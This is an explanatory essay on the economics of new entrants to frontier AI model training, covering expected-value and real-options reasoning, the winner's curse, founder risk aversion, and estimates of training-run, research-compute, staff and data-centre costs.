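# Expected-value reasoning about new entrants to frontier AI when training costs hundreds of millions of dollars

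## What it means for a newcomer to train a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best available at the time. The same model can write prose, program, work through physics problems and operate other software, whereas older AI systems did one job each. In December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also train large models in the United States, as do Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

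Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a price that would keep newcomers out of most industries. Many AI forecasters expect some to enter this one anyway. They reason that if a successful developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even a small chance of becoming one is worth more than the cost of trying, so somebody will try. Whether newcomers enter affects how many companies will control the most capable AI systems and what would happen if the current leaders slowed down.

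Economists call firms already in a market incumbents; here, these are the developers already training frontier models. An entrant, or newcomer, is any other organisation that sets out to train them. It may be a start-up or an established firm from another business.

### The training run

A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start random. During pre-training, the developer runs trillions of fragments of text, images and sound through the model, which predicts a missing piece of each, usually the next word. A program measures the error, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. The developer gives the model good answers to imitate, then sets it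 tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that must pass a test, and reinforces the behavior that led to success.

The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Before it starts, the developer uses computing power for experiments, failed runs and generating artificial training data. Research compute is the total, including the final run, and can be several times larger than the final run alone. Published training costs often cover only the final run.

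Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and companies, speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of that period, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers usually get less than half of that in practice. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run that size would take one chip roughly 5,000 years, or 20,000 chips about three months. The chips cannot work separately, because each adjustment of the model's weights draws on results from all of them, so the developer has to connect them with very fast links, normally inside one data centre or a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as taking weeks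 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

A newcomer with less money could train on 2,000 chips over two and a half years, but competitors would keep releasing better models in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, for about a year after March 2023. From February 2024 to mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that pace, an entrant that aimed to match the current best model and took eighteen months to hire, build and train would see the lead change about ten times before it finished.

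The phrase "about as capable" in the definition leaves open how close to the top a model must be. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored roughly what OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored the previous December. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored well above both. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the same kind of lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. Newcomers have reached the frontier several times if a three-month lag is acceptable, but very rarely if only first place counts, so people who disagree about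 entry may just be defining the frontier differently.

### Four kinds of entrant

People take start-ups by former laboratory staff seriously because of Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded and which now competes with OpenAI for first place. Others have done the same. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, and a venture by Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist. One of the newest is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded with three colleagues in August 2026. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced that the company had 43 people and $1.2 billion by December. Founders like these know how a frontier laboratory works and can recruit from one, but they begin without customers or data centres.

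Probably not all of them are entrants in the strict sense. Axios points out that many chose fields they thought the large laboratories had neglected. Discovery Loop's stated aim is AI for problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Mirendil, which two researchers started after a short time at Anthropic, plans to sell AI that improves AI (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). A company can do either without training a general-purpose model that matches the best, so a count of well-funded AI start-ups will overstate how many are trying to reach the frontier.

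Unlike start-ups, companies rich from another business can fund training themselves. Amazon has data centres, cloud customers and enough profit to absorb years of losses. Its model Ergo is the best American open-weight model, though it is 177 days behind the leaders by Raschka's count. Meta pays for its models with advertising revenue, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Such companies can also buy part of an incumbent, which a start-up can't. Amazon and Google both hold large investments in Anthropic, and a company with that kind of stake has less to gain from building a rival model.

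A third route is backing from one wealthy founder. Musk started xAI in 2023, long after OpenAI and Google, and it has since built Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Jeff Bezos is backer and co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, which applies AI to manufacturing. A founder with that much money can act on a hunch without a committee's consent. Even so, outside investors also supplied billions to xAI.

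State-backed projects have the smallest track record. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, an open language model, in 2025, and it fell well short of the frontier. A government could also become a frontier developer by taking over existing laboratories, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, but this would not increase the number of developers. A state may also want a model for security or independence, in which case expected profit is a poor guide to what it will do.

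### The argument for entry

The case that training costs will not keep newcomers out rests on four premises.

1. The prize for success is very large.
2. The cost of trying is small beside the capital available.
3. A newcomer can obtain the know-how.
4. Someone with money will act on the expected value.

The incumbents' revenue is the obvious evidence of how much a successful newcomer could earn. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Less than a year earlier, the company had projected about $9 billion for the end of 2025. Some investors expect far more, because they think AI able to do most human work would capture a large part of what the world now spends on wages.

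A final training run looks affordable beside sums like these. It costs a few hundred million dollars, which is less than Discovery Loop raised in its first funding round, and the large technology companies could pay for it with a few weeks' profit. The comparison is fair only if the training run is most of what an entrant must buy.

Know-how spreads through several channels. Researchers take what they have learned to new employers. Developers of open-weight models release the weights and often describe their methods. A newcomer can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheap, but because it needs a stronger model to copy, it cannot by itself surpass the best models. Epoch AI's figures give some indication of how far know-how has spread. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 appeared, on about a seventh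 of the estimated training compute. Computing power achieves less without know-how. xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, scored slightly lower on nearly eight times GPT-5's compute. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, so the ratios are rough.

The last premise uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one in a hundred chance of owning a company worth $100 billion has an expected value of $1 billion, so an investor who cares only about averages should be willing to pay $500 million for it. The break-even probability, at which the investor neither gains nor loses on average, is one in two hundred. The argument needs only one willing investor, even if ninety-nine others decline. That makes the premise easy to satisfy, but it also means that the most optimistic investor decides whether the company is funded,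 and the most optimistic of a hundred estimates is probably too high.

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that people will try. Suppose a dozen newcomers each have an independent one per cent chance of success. The probability that none of them succeeds is nearly nine in ten. In that case the list of frontier developers would stay the same, even though every backer may have made a sensible bet.

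### The opposing view

Sceptics start with the bill. The cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay if the trend continued. A newcomer therefore faces a series of payments, each larger than the last, and falls behind as soon as it misses one. What it has already spent on an outdated model is a sunk cost, money that it cannot recover by giving up. The incumbents' budgets give a sense of the pace. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records. At the later rate the 2023 budget would last four days. (These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what training alone requires.)

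If a newcomer's model succeeds, the company needs more chips to serve its users. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity.

The next objection is that incumbents can copy an entrant's better idea. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering sharply raised its performance. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later, and soon every major developer had one. Had a small start-up made that discovery, it would have needed a year or two to build a large data centre, while incumbents applied the idea in the data centres they already had. On this view, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most chips, wherever the idea came from. Accordingly, a contributor to the online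 discussion *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) could name only five companies that might have the computing power frontier training would need in 2026.

This objection and the third premise both depend on knowledge leaking easily. Leaks help a newcomer get close to the frontier by learning what the incumbents know, but they also make it harder to profit from passing the frontier, because the incumbents can learn what the newcomer invents.

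Competition may also reduce the value of success. A trained model earns money only while customers prefer it to the alternatives, and that time can be short when a new leader appears every few weeks. Economists call this loss of earning power economic depreciation. Rivals also push prices down towards the cost of running the model, which shrinks the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that if open-weight models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, the model will become a commodity and the laboratories' margins will collapse. Part of a newcomer's revenue would be business stealing, meaning sales taken from rivals without adding to total demand, and the next newcomer can take those sales again. Under free entry, firms keep arriving until one more would lose money. The $100 billion in the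 investor's calculation is therefore the value of success in a market already crowded by firms whose investors reasoned the same way. China may offer an early example, as its six leading AI firms are months behind the frontier and earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The objection that rising costs shut newcomers out is in tension with the objection that competition will erode the prize. If newcomers can't get in, they can't compete the prize away, and it stays large for anyone who does enter. Costs have not shut newcomers out if the prize is shrinking because they keep arriving. A sceptic who holds both objections has to argue that the incumbents will erode the prize themselves, by matching each other's models and undercutting each other's prices while the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

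## How the expected value of entry is calculated

An investor who is deciding whether to fund a newcomer needs three numbers: the cost of the attempt (C), the probability that it succeeds (p) and the value of the company if it does (V). If failure leaves nothing behind, the attempt brings in pV on average. An investor who cares only about averages should therefore enter when

pV > C

Dividing both sides by V gives the break-even probability, C/V.

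A hypothetical entrant that spends $500 million trying to build a company worth $20 billion needs a 2.5 per cent chance of success to break even on average. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the investor makes $500 million on average. If it is 1 per cent, the investor loses $300 million on average. If success would produce a company worth only $2 billion, the break-even probability rises to 25 per cent, which is high for a company that has not yet trained a model.

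Much of the disagreement about entry comes from different estimates of V, the value of success. Someone who expects success to be worth $200 billion needs only a one-in-four-hundred chance of it to justify entry, and it is very hard to show that a well-funded team's chance is lower. Backers who are free to choose V can therefore justify almost any project.

### Spending in stages

In the example so far, the entrant commits all $500 million at the start. Most real projects spread out their spending, as Trigeorgis notes in *Real Options*, a primer on valuing investments whose owners can change course. Suppose the entrant first spends $50 million on a trial, perhaps training a small model with the method it plans to use at full scale. The trial has a one in five chance of succeeding. If it fails, the entrant gives up. If it succeeds, the entrant spends the remaining $450 million and has a 12.5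 per cent chance of reaching the frontier.

| | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2.5% | 20% × 12.5% = 2.5% |
| Expected payoff | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected spending | $500 million | $50 million + 20% × $450 million = $140 million |
| Expected profit | zero | $360 million |

The staged plan is worth $360 million more because, four times out of five, the entrant learns that it should stop and avoids spending the remaining $450 million.

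Economists call this the value of an option to abandon, by analogy with financial options, which give their owner the right but not the obligation to buy or sell something later. *Investment under Uncertainty*, by Dixit and Pindyck, sets out the theory. Trigeorgis treats the full value of a project as the value of a fixed plan plus the value of being able to change the plan. The fixed plan in the table is worth nothing, so all $360 million comes from being able to change it.

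*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives a smaller example with the same structure. A project needs $1 now, with a 50% chance that it will then need another $4 to finish. The finished project is worth $2.80. Finishing it whatever the cost loses 20 cents on average, because the expected cost is $3. But the investor can abandon the project if it needs the extra $4. The first dollar then buys a 50% chance of $2.80, which is worth $1.40, for an average gain of 40 cents.

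For an AI newcomer, this makes the 2.5 per cent threshold too strict. If a $50 million trial screens out four attempts in five, an attempt that passes needs a 3.5 per cent chance of success at full scale, which is 0.7 per cent counted from the start. An investor can therefore sensibly fund a company's trial even if funding its full plan all at once would lose money on average.

The option's value depends on how well the trial predicts success at full scale, and is zero if the trial predicts nothing. The example assumes that no entrant that fails the trial could have succeeded at full scale. If one entrant in five still passes but half of those that would have succeeded fail the trial, the overall chance of success drops to 1.25 per cent and the expected profit to $110 million. An investor can probably learn from small training runs whether a team is competent, but not what rivals will have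 released by the time the full-size model is ready.

Staging the investment also doesn't make entry worthwhile when the prize is small. If V is $2 billion, an entrant that has passed its trial would be paying $450 million for a 12.5 per cent chance worth $250 million. It should stop there, so it had no reason to run the trial. The option to stop helps only investors who use it. An investor who pays for the full-scale run after a failed trial, because they have already spent so much, is back to an expected profit of zero.

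### Discounting, resale and waiting

The $20 billion arrives years after the spending, if at all. To find its value today, an investor divides it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return available on investments of similar risk and t is the number of years. At 20 per cent a year for five years, $20 billion is worth about $8 billion today. The break-even probability for the all-at-once plan rises from 2.5 to 6.2 per cent. The staged plan's expected profit falls from $360 million to about $60 million if all the spending is treated as immediate. Because p already accounts for the risk of failure, investors who also use a high rate to allow for it are counting it twice, which would make them reject good projects.

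Resale value, by contrast, lowers the break-even probability. If a failed entrant can recover a sum S, that probability becomes (C − S)/(V − S). Recovering $150 million would lower it from 2.5 to about 1.8 per cent, leaving discounting aside. Trigeorgis points out that general-purpose equipment keeps more of its value than specialised equipment. AI chips are fairly general-purpose, because any developer can use them, but an entrant gets nothing back for electricity, salaries or rented chips.

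*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price. It also gives the more worrying example of a steel plant. When demand for steel falls, the owner can still sell the plant to another steel company, but that company faces the same weak demand and will pay little. Similarly, an AI entrant that fails through its own mistakes can sell its chips in a healthy market, but one that fails because demand for AI is lower than expected will be selling at the same time as everyone else.

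The investor can also wait. Pindyck imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building the factory today is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $386. Building now can therefore be a mistake even if the project passes the pV > C test.

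Whether waiting makes sense depends on what the investor is unsure about. In his 1992 paper, Pindyck distinguishes technical uncertainty, which only doing the project can resolve, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which change even if no one invests. An entrant that doubts its own training method should run a small trial now, because it can't find out whether the method works by waiting. If it is mainly unsure about the price of chips, it has a reason to wait.

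Pindyck accepts that waiting to enter loses its appeal when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. At the AI frontier, waiting makes any fixed level of performance cheaper to reach, but the best models improve in the meantime. By the time DeepSeek matched GPT-5's score with far less computing power, GPT-5 was no longer the best model.

Trigeorgis adds the growth option. A project that loses money by itself may leave the company with the staff, equipment and experience to profit from the next one. Backers of an AI newcomer can defend a mediocre first model this way, and they may well be right. But the same defence could be made for any loss-making project, so it is weak until they estimate what the next model would cost and how likely it is to succeed.

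### Problems with multiplying averages

V is an average over very different kinds of success. The $20 billion might reflect a 2.4 per cent chance of building a $5 billion company and a 0.1 per cent chance of building a $380 billion one. The expected payoff is still $500 million, but $380 million of it comes from the one-in-a-thousand outcome. If the true probability of that outcome is one in two thousand, the expected payoff falls to $310 million. We can't tell which probability is right from past attempts, because far fewer than a thousand organisations have tried. Anthropic's success shows that very large payoffs happen, but a single case is poor evidence of how often they do.

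Multiplying an average p by an average V also assumes that the two are unrelated. They probably aren't, since leaks of know-how make the frontier easier to reach but less profitable. Suppose know-how is equally likely to leak or to stay secret. If it leaks, the entrant has a 4.5 per cent chance of building a company worth $4 billion. If it stays secret, the entrant has a 0.5 per cent chance of building one worth $36 billion. The averages are still 2.5 per cent and $20 billion, and their product is $500 million. But the entrant's expected payoff is $180 million either way, so the simple formula overstates it by a factor of nearly three.

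The error can also run the other way. A brilliant team may be more likely to reach the frontier and better at earning money from it. If the 4.5 per cent chance went with the $36 billion company and the 0.5 per cent chance with the $4 billion one, the expected payoff would be $820 million. It is an open question which effect is stronger at the AI frontier. But developers have copied one another quickly, which suggests that, at least for imitators, the frontier will not be both easy to reach and highly profitable.

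Success is also worth less if others succeed at the same time. Suppose the entrant has eleven rivals, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of success, and sharing the frontier with any of them would cut the company's value from $20 billion to $5 billion. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one rival succeeds is about 24 per cent. The average value of success then falls to roughly $16 billion, and the break-even probability rises slightly, to 3.1 per cent. But the attempts may not be independent, since one leaked method could help several entrants at once. If some rival succeeds in half of the cases in which the entrant does, break-even is 4 per cent.

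### The winner's curse

The investors who fund a newcomer tend to be the most optimistic of those who considered it. Suppose a hundred investors study the same company, whose true chance of success is 1 per cent. Their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and about two-thirds fall between 0.5 and 2 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about nine of the hundred will put the chance above the 2.5 per cent needed to break even. Those nine offer the money because they expect a profit, but the attempt loses $300 million on average.

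Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described this effect in 1971, and it became known as the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains their reasoning. Several companies bid for the right to drill on the same land, and the oil is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates differ, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Even if the experts are right on average, the highest estimate is usually too high. According to *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (Thaler and Imas, 2025), the engineers discovered the effect after noticing that the sites their company won usually held less oil than it had expected.

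The oil industry's results are less clear-cut than the theory, with stronger evidence that companies overbid than that they lost money by it. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 leases that companies bought in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969, which found that about 62 per cent of the leases were dry and that the average loss per lease was $192,128 in present value. Another team studied the same sales with a different discount rate and different oil prices, and concluded that the companies had made money. But it also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

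More rivals make the winner's curse worse, because the highest of many estimates is likely to be further from the truth. Careful bidders should respond by bidding less, but people tend to bid more. In experiments that Thaler describes, groups of three to five bidders made about 65 per cent of the profit predicted for rational players. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, where rational players would have made $4.68.

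Several AI start-ups can get funding at once, unlike rival bidders for an oil lease. But in both cases, the investors who put up the money tend to be the most optimistic ones. When several funds want a stake in the same start-up, the process is close to an auction, since the founders can choose whoever accepts the highest valuation.

A single investor can make a similar mistake without rivals, by comparing many start-ups and backing the one with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen project will disappoint on average even if the estimates are unbiased. If three projects are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85, so the investor expects to gain 0.85 from a project worth nothing. With thirty projects, the highest estimate exceeds the project's value by about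 two standard deviations on average, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment is smaller when the projects differ in true value, which still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

Investors can adjust their estimate of a newcomer's chance of success towards the success rate of similar projects, with a larger adjustment when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose similar newcomers succeed 1 per cent of the time, and an investor's own analysis of this one gives 4 per cent. If the investor trusts both figures equally, a sensible compromise is about 2 per cent, which is double the lower figure and half the higher one. If the attempt costs $500 million and success is worth $20 billion, a 4 per cent chance yields an average profit of $300 million, while a 2 per cent chance yields an average loss of $100 million. In frontier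 AI, so few newcomers have tried that the 1 per cent would itself be a guess.

Thaler notes that the curse would disappear if every bidder were fully rational, because they would all make this kind of correction. To the extent that investors don't make it, more newcomers will get funded, and they will do worse than their backers expect. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) makes a related point about people who share a concern for the common good. If any one of them can act alone, and each follows their own judgment, someone will act more often than is best. Entry may therefore happen even if a forecaster shows that it is a bad investment.

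### Why a fund and a founder weigh the same gamble differently

Two investors who agree on every number can still make different choices. A fund that backs a hundred staged attempts like the one in the table would expect to spend $14 billion and get $50 billion back. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be about 8 per cent. An investor who backs only one attempt has the same average profit per attempt, but a 97.5 per cent chance of losing money.

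No fund will find a hundred independent attempts to build frontier AI to invest in. It would instead hold a few AI companies among many other investments, which protects it if one team fails but not if the whole AI industry disappoints. Industry-wide uncertainty can discourage investment even at the scale of an entire economy. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a planner who decides how much the economy invests in computing power may invest more cautiously when it is unclear how much automation will require.

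A founder can spread the risk far less, because years of work go into one company. Economists represent the founder's caution with a utility function, which describes how much a given amount of wealth matters to the person who has it. A common choice is −1/w, where w is wealth, which makes an extra dollar matter much less to someone who is already rich.

Suppose a founder's savings and future salary are worth $5 million, and the founder would own a tenth of the $20 billion company. A 2.5 per cent chance of $2 billion has an expected value of $50 million, but its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum the founder would accept instead, is only about $128,000. Even an infinite prize would have a certainty equivalent of about $128,000, because the founder would still have a 97.5 per cent chance of gaining nothing. Better odds would make more difference than a bigger prize, and so would a salary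 that investors raise as soon as the trial succeeds.

Actual payoffs to founders show a similar pattern. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied founders of venture-backed companies. These founders received an average of $5.8 million when their company was sold or went public, but almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received more than a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward found that, compared with the pay from a safe job, starting a company was worth only slightly more than zero to a founder as cautious as the one above.

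By contrast, under the same function, someone with $200 billion would value a 2.5 per cent chance of another $2 billion at about $49.5 million, almost its full expected value. This is one reason a single wealthy backer may fund an attempt that a founder of ordinary means would turn down.

Companies that have staked everything on AI are closer to the founder's position. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation of why the company would not buy as much computing power as its fastest growth path implied. If it prepared for $1 trillion in revenue and took in $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". A fund with a small stake in Anthropic might still prefer the larger purchase, since a bankruptcy would cost it only that stake.

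## What it costs to reach the frontier

In the examples so far, an attempt to reach the frontier costs $500 million. That is a reasonable price for a final training run, but a newcomer also has to pay for the experiments that come before it, the people who design them and, unless it rents one, a data centre.

### Turning operations into dollars

Developers usually price computing by the chip-hour, so the cost of a run depends on how many chip-hours it takes:

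cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs about $140 million, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $700 million. GPT-5's final run would cost about $93 million at these rates and Grok 4's about $700 million, if the speculative compute estimates for the two models are right.

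The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same formula with a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Within those ranges, 10²⁶ FLOP could cost from $120 million to $560 million. They chose low utilisation because they were studying Chinese companies and assumed those companies trained on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links between chips. An entrant that can buy better chips should achieve higher utilisation.

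Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pre-training because the model must generate answers to learn from, and chips run far below their peak speed while generating text. At 10 per cent utilisation, each operation costs four times as much as at 40 per cent. Developers can save money by using less precise arithmetic. By Denain and Wu's figures, the H800 performs about one and a half times as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which cuts the cost per operation by a third if utilisation stays the same.

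For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre than about the number of operations, so it estimated the training cost from the chips used. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The logarithmic midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million, while the lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. Outsiders can't estimate the cost of most recent models much more precisely, because the leading developers no longer publish the details.

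### How fast the final run has become dearer

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* covers the period up to the end of 2023, when developers disclosed more. It examines 41 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Its preferred method bases hardware costs on the value the hardware loses during the run, rather than on rental prices. Because better chips keep arriving, the study assumes that existing ones lose about 28 per cent of their value a year. A new $30,000 chip used for three months of training therefore adds roughly $2,400 to the total. The study then adds the cost of networking equipment and electricity.

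By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of a run, other server components 29 per cent, networking 17 per cent and energy about a tenth. The growth rate of 2.4-fold a year has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Pricing the same chip-hours at public rental rates roughly doubles the cost of a typical model but barely changes the growth rate, which becomes 2.5-fold a year.

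If the trend had continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, but growth has probably been a little slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, which uses the same method of counting lost hardware value plus energy. The cost rose roughly tenfold in the forty months from GPT-4 to July 2026, or about twofold a year, reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. The database has cost estimates for only some models, though, so it may well be missing the most expensive one. A newcomer renting hardware at public prices would probably pay more than these figures, perhaps double.

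Insiders expected the cost of a training run to grow faster, and the 2024 study cites Amodei's prediction that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Total spending on computing has grown much faster than the cost of a run, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of that spending pays for serving customers, and much of the rest goes to research.

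### Research compute

Denain and Wu estimated how much of a developer's research compute goes into final runs. Companies rarely publish what they spend on research computing, but MiniMax and Z.ai had to when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the size of their final runs. Because a company pays for research some months before it releases the result, Denain and Wu compared a year of each company's spending with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. They then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

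| | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Research compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

These shares have wide error bars. Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip prices and, where a developer had disclosed too little, the size of the run. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That share is probably too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's research figure covers only computing that it bought from others, not its own machines, so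 its true share may be smaller than 12.3 per cent.

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI is also partly a guess. According to Epoch AI, documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and counted $2 billion. If the phrase meant three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs about 8 per cent. None of these corrections would raise the final run's share above half.

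A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs $700 million, which implies $3.1 billion of research compute at MiniMax's ratio and $7.3 billion at OpenAI's. If success is worth $20 billion, an entrant that commits everything at the start needs a 3.5 per cent chance of success to break even on the final run alone, 15 per cent at MiniMax's ratio and 36 per cent at OpenAI's. A backer who looks only at the training run can therefore underestimate the break-even probability by a factor of ten.

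OpenAI's ratio is probably too high for most newcomers. Its research budget supported several products, including a video generator, and paid for some discoveries that others have since learned. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and they conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* used a much lower ratio, assuming that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, based on older models such as GPT-3 and on Meta's computing infrastructure. That would put the research compute for a $700 million run between $840 million and $2.8 billion. But the lower ratio covers only the work on one model, while Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on research computing. An entrant whose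 first design works might pay close to the lower figure, but one that has to test several designs will pay more.

The order of the spending matters too. In the previous section's staged plan, the entrant risked a tenth of its money on a trial and kept the rest for the full-scale run. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took only about a tenth of the spending. An entrant that divided its budget similarly could still stop at any point, but it might have spent most of its money by the time it was ready to start the final run.

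The spending an entrant has to match is also rising. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If about half of its computing goes to research and training, as in 2025, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research compute this year, five times as much as in 2024.

### Staff

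Epoch AI also broke down three developers' operating expenses for 2025. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's projections, which don't separate staff from other costs.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic | MiniMax (nine months) | Z.ai (six months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
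| Other | | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar it spent on research compute, and Z.ai spent 39 cents. Anthropic spent at most 71 cents. If a newcomer kept to the Chinese companies' proportions, staff would add between $1 billion and $3 billion to the research compute figures above. A newcomer could probably spend proportionally less on staff, since a team that uses ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many people.

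Staff accounted for a larger share of the cost in the earlier period. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* attributes 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B to research staff, or 19 to 33 per cent if equity pay is excluded. A start-up can therefore spend less cash by paying staff in equity, but its investors still bear the cost because they own less of the company if it succeeds.

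### Renting chips or building a data centre

A developer that trains on its own chips has to pay for them up front. GPT-4's final run used up about $40 million of hardware value and electricity, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy, according to the same study. The gap is similar today. To finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, an entrant would need the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, so the entrant would need about 180 megawatts. *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the upfront cost scales roughly in proportion to power, the entrant's data centre would cost nearly $7 billion to build, about ten times the $700 million it would cost to rent chips for the run.

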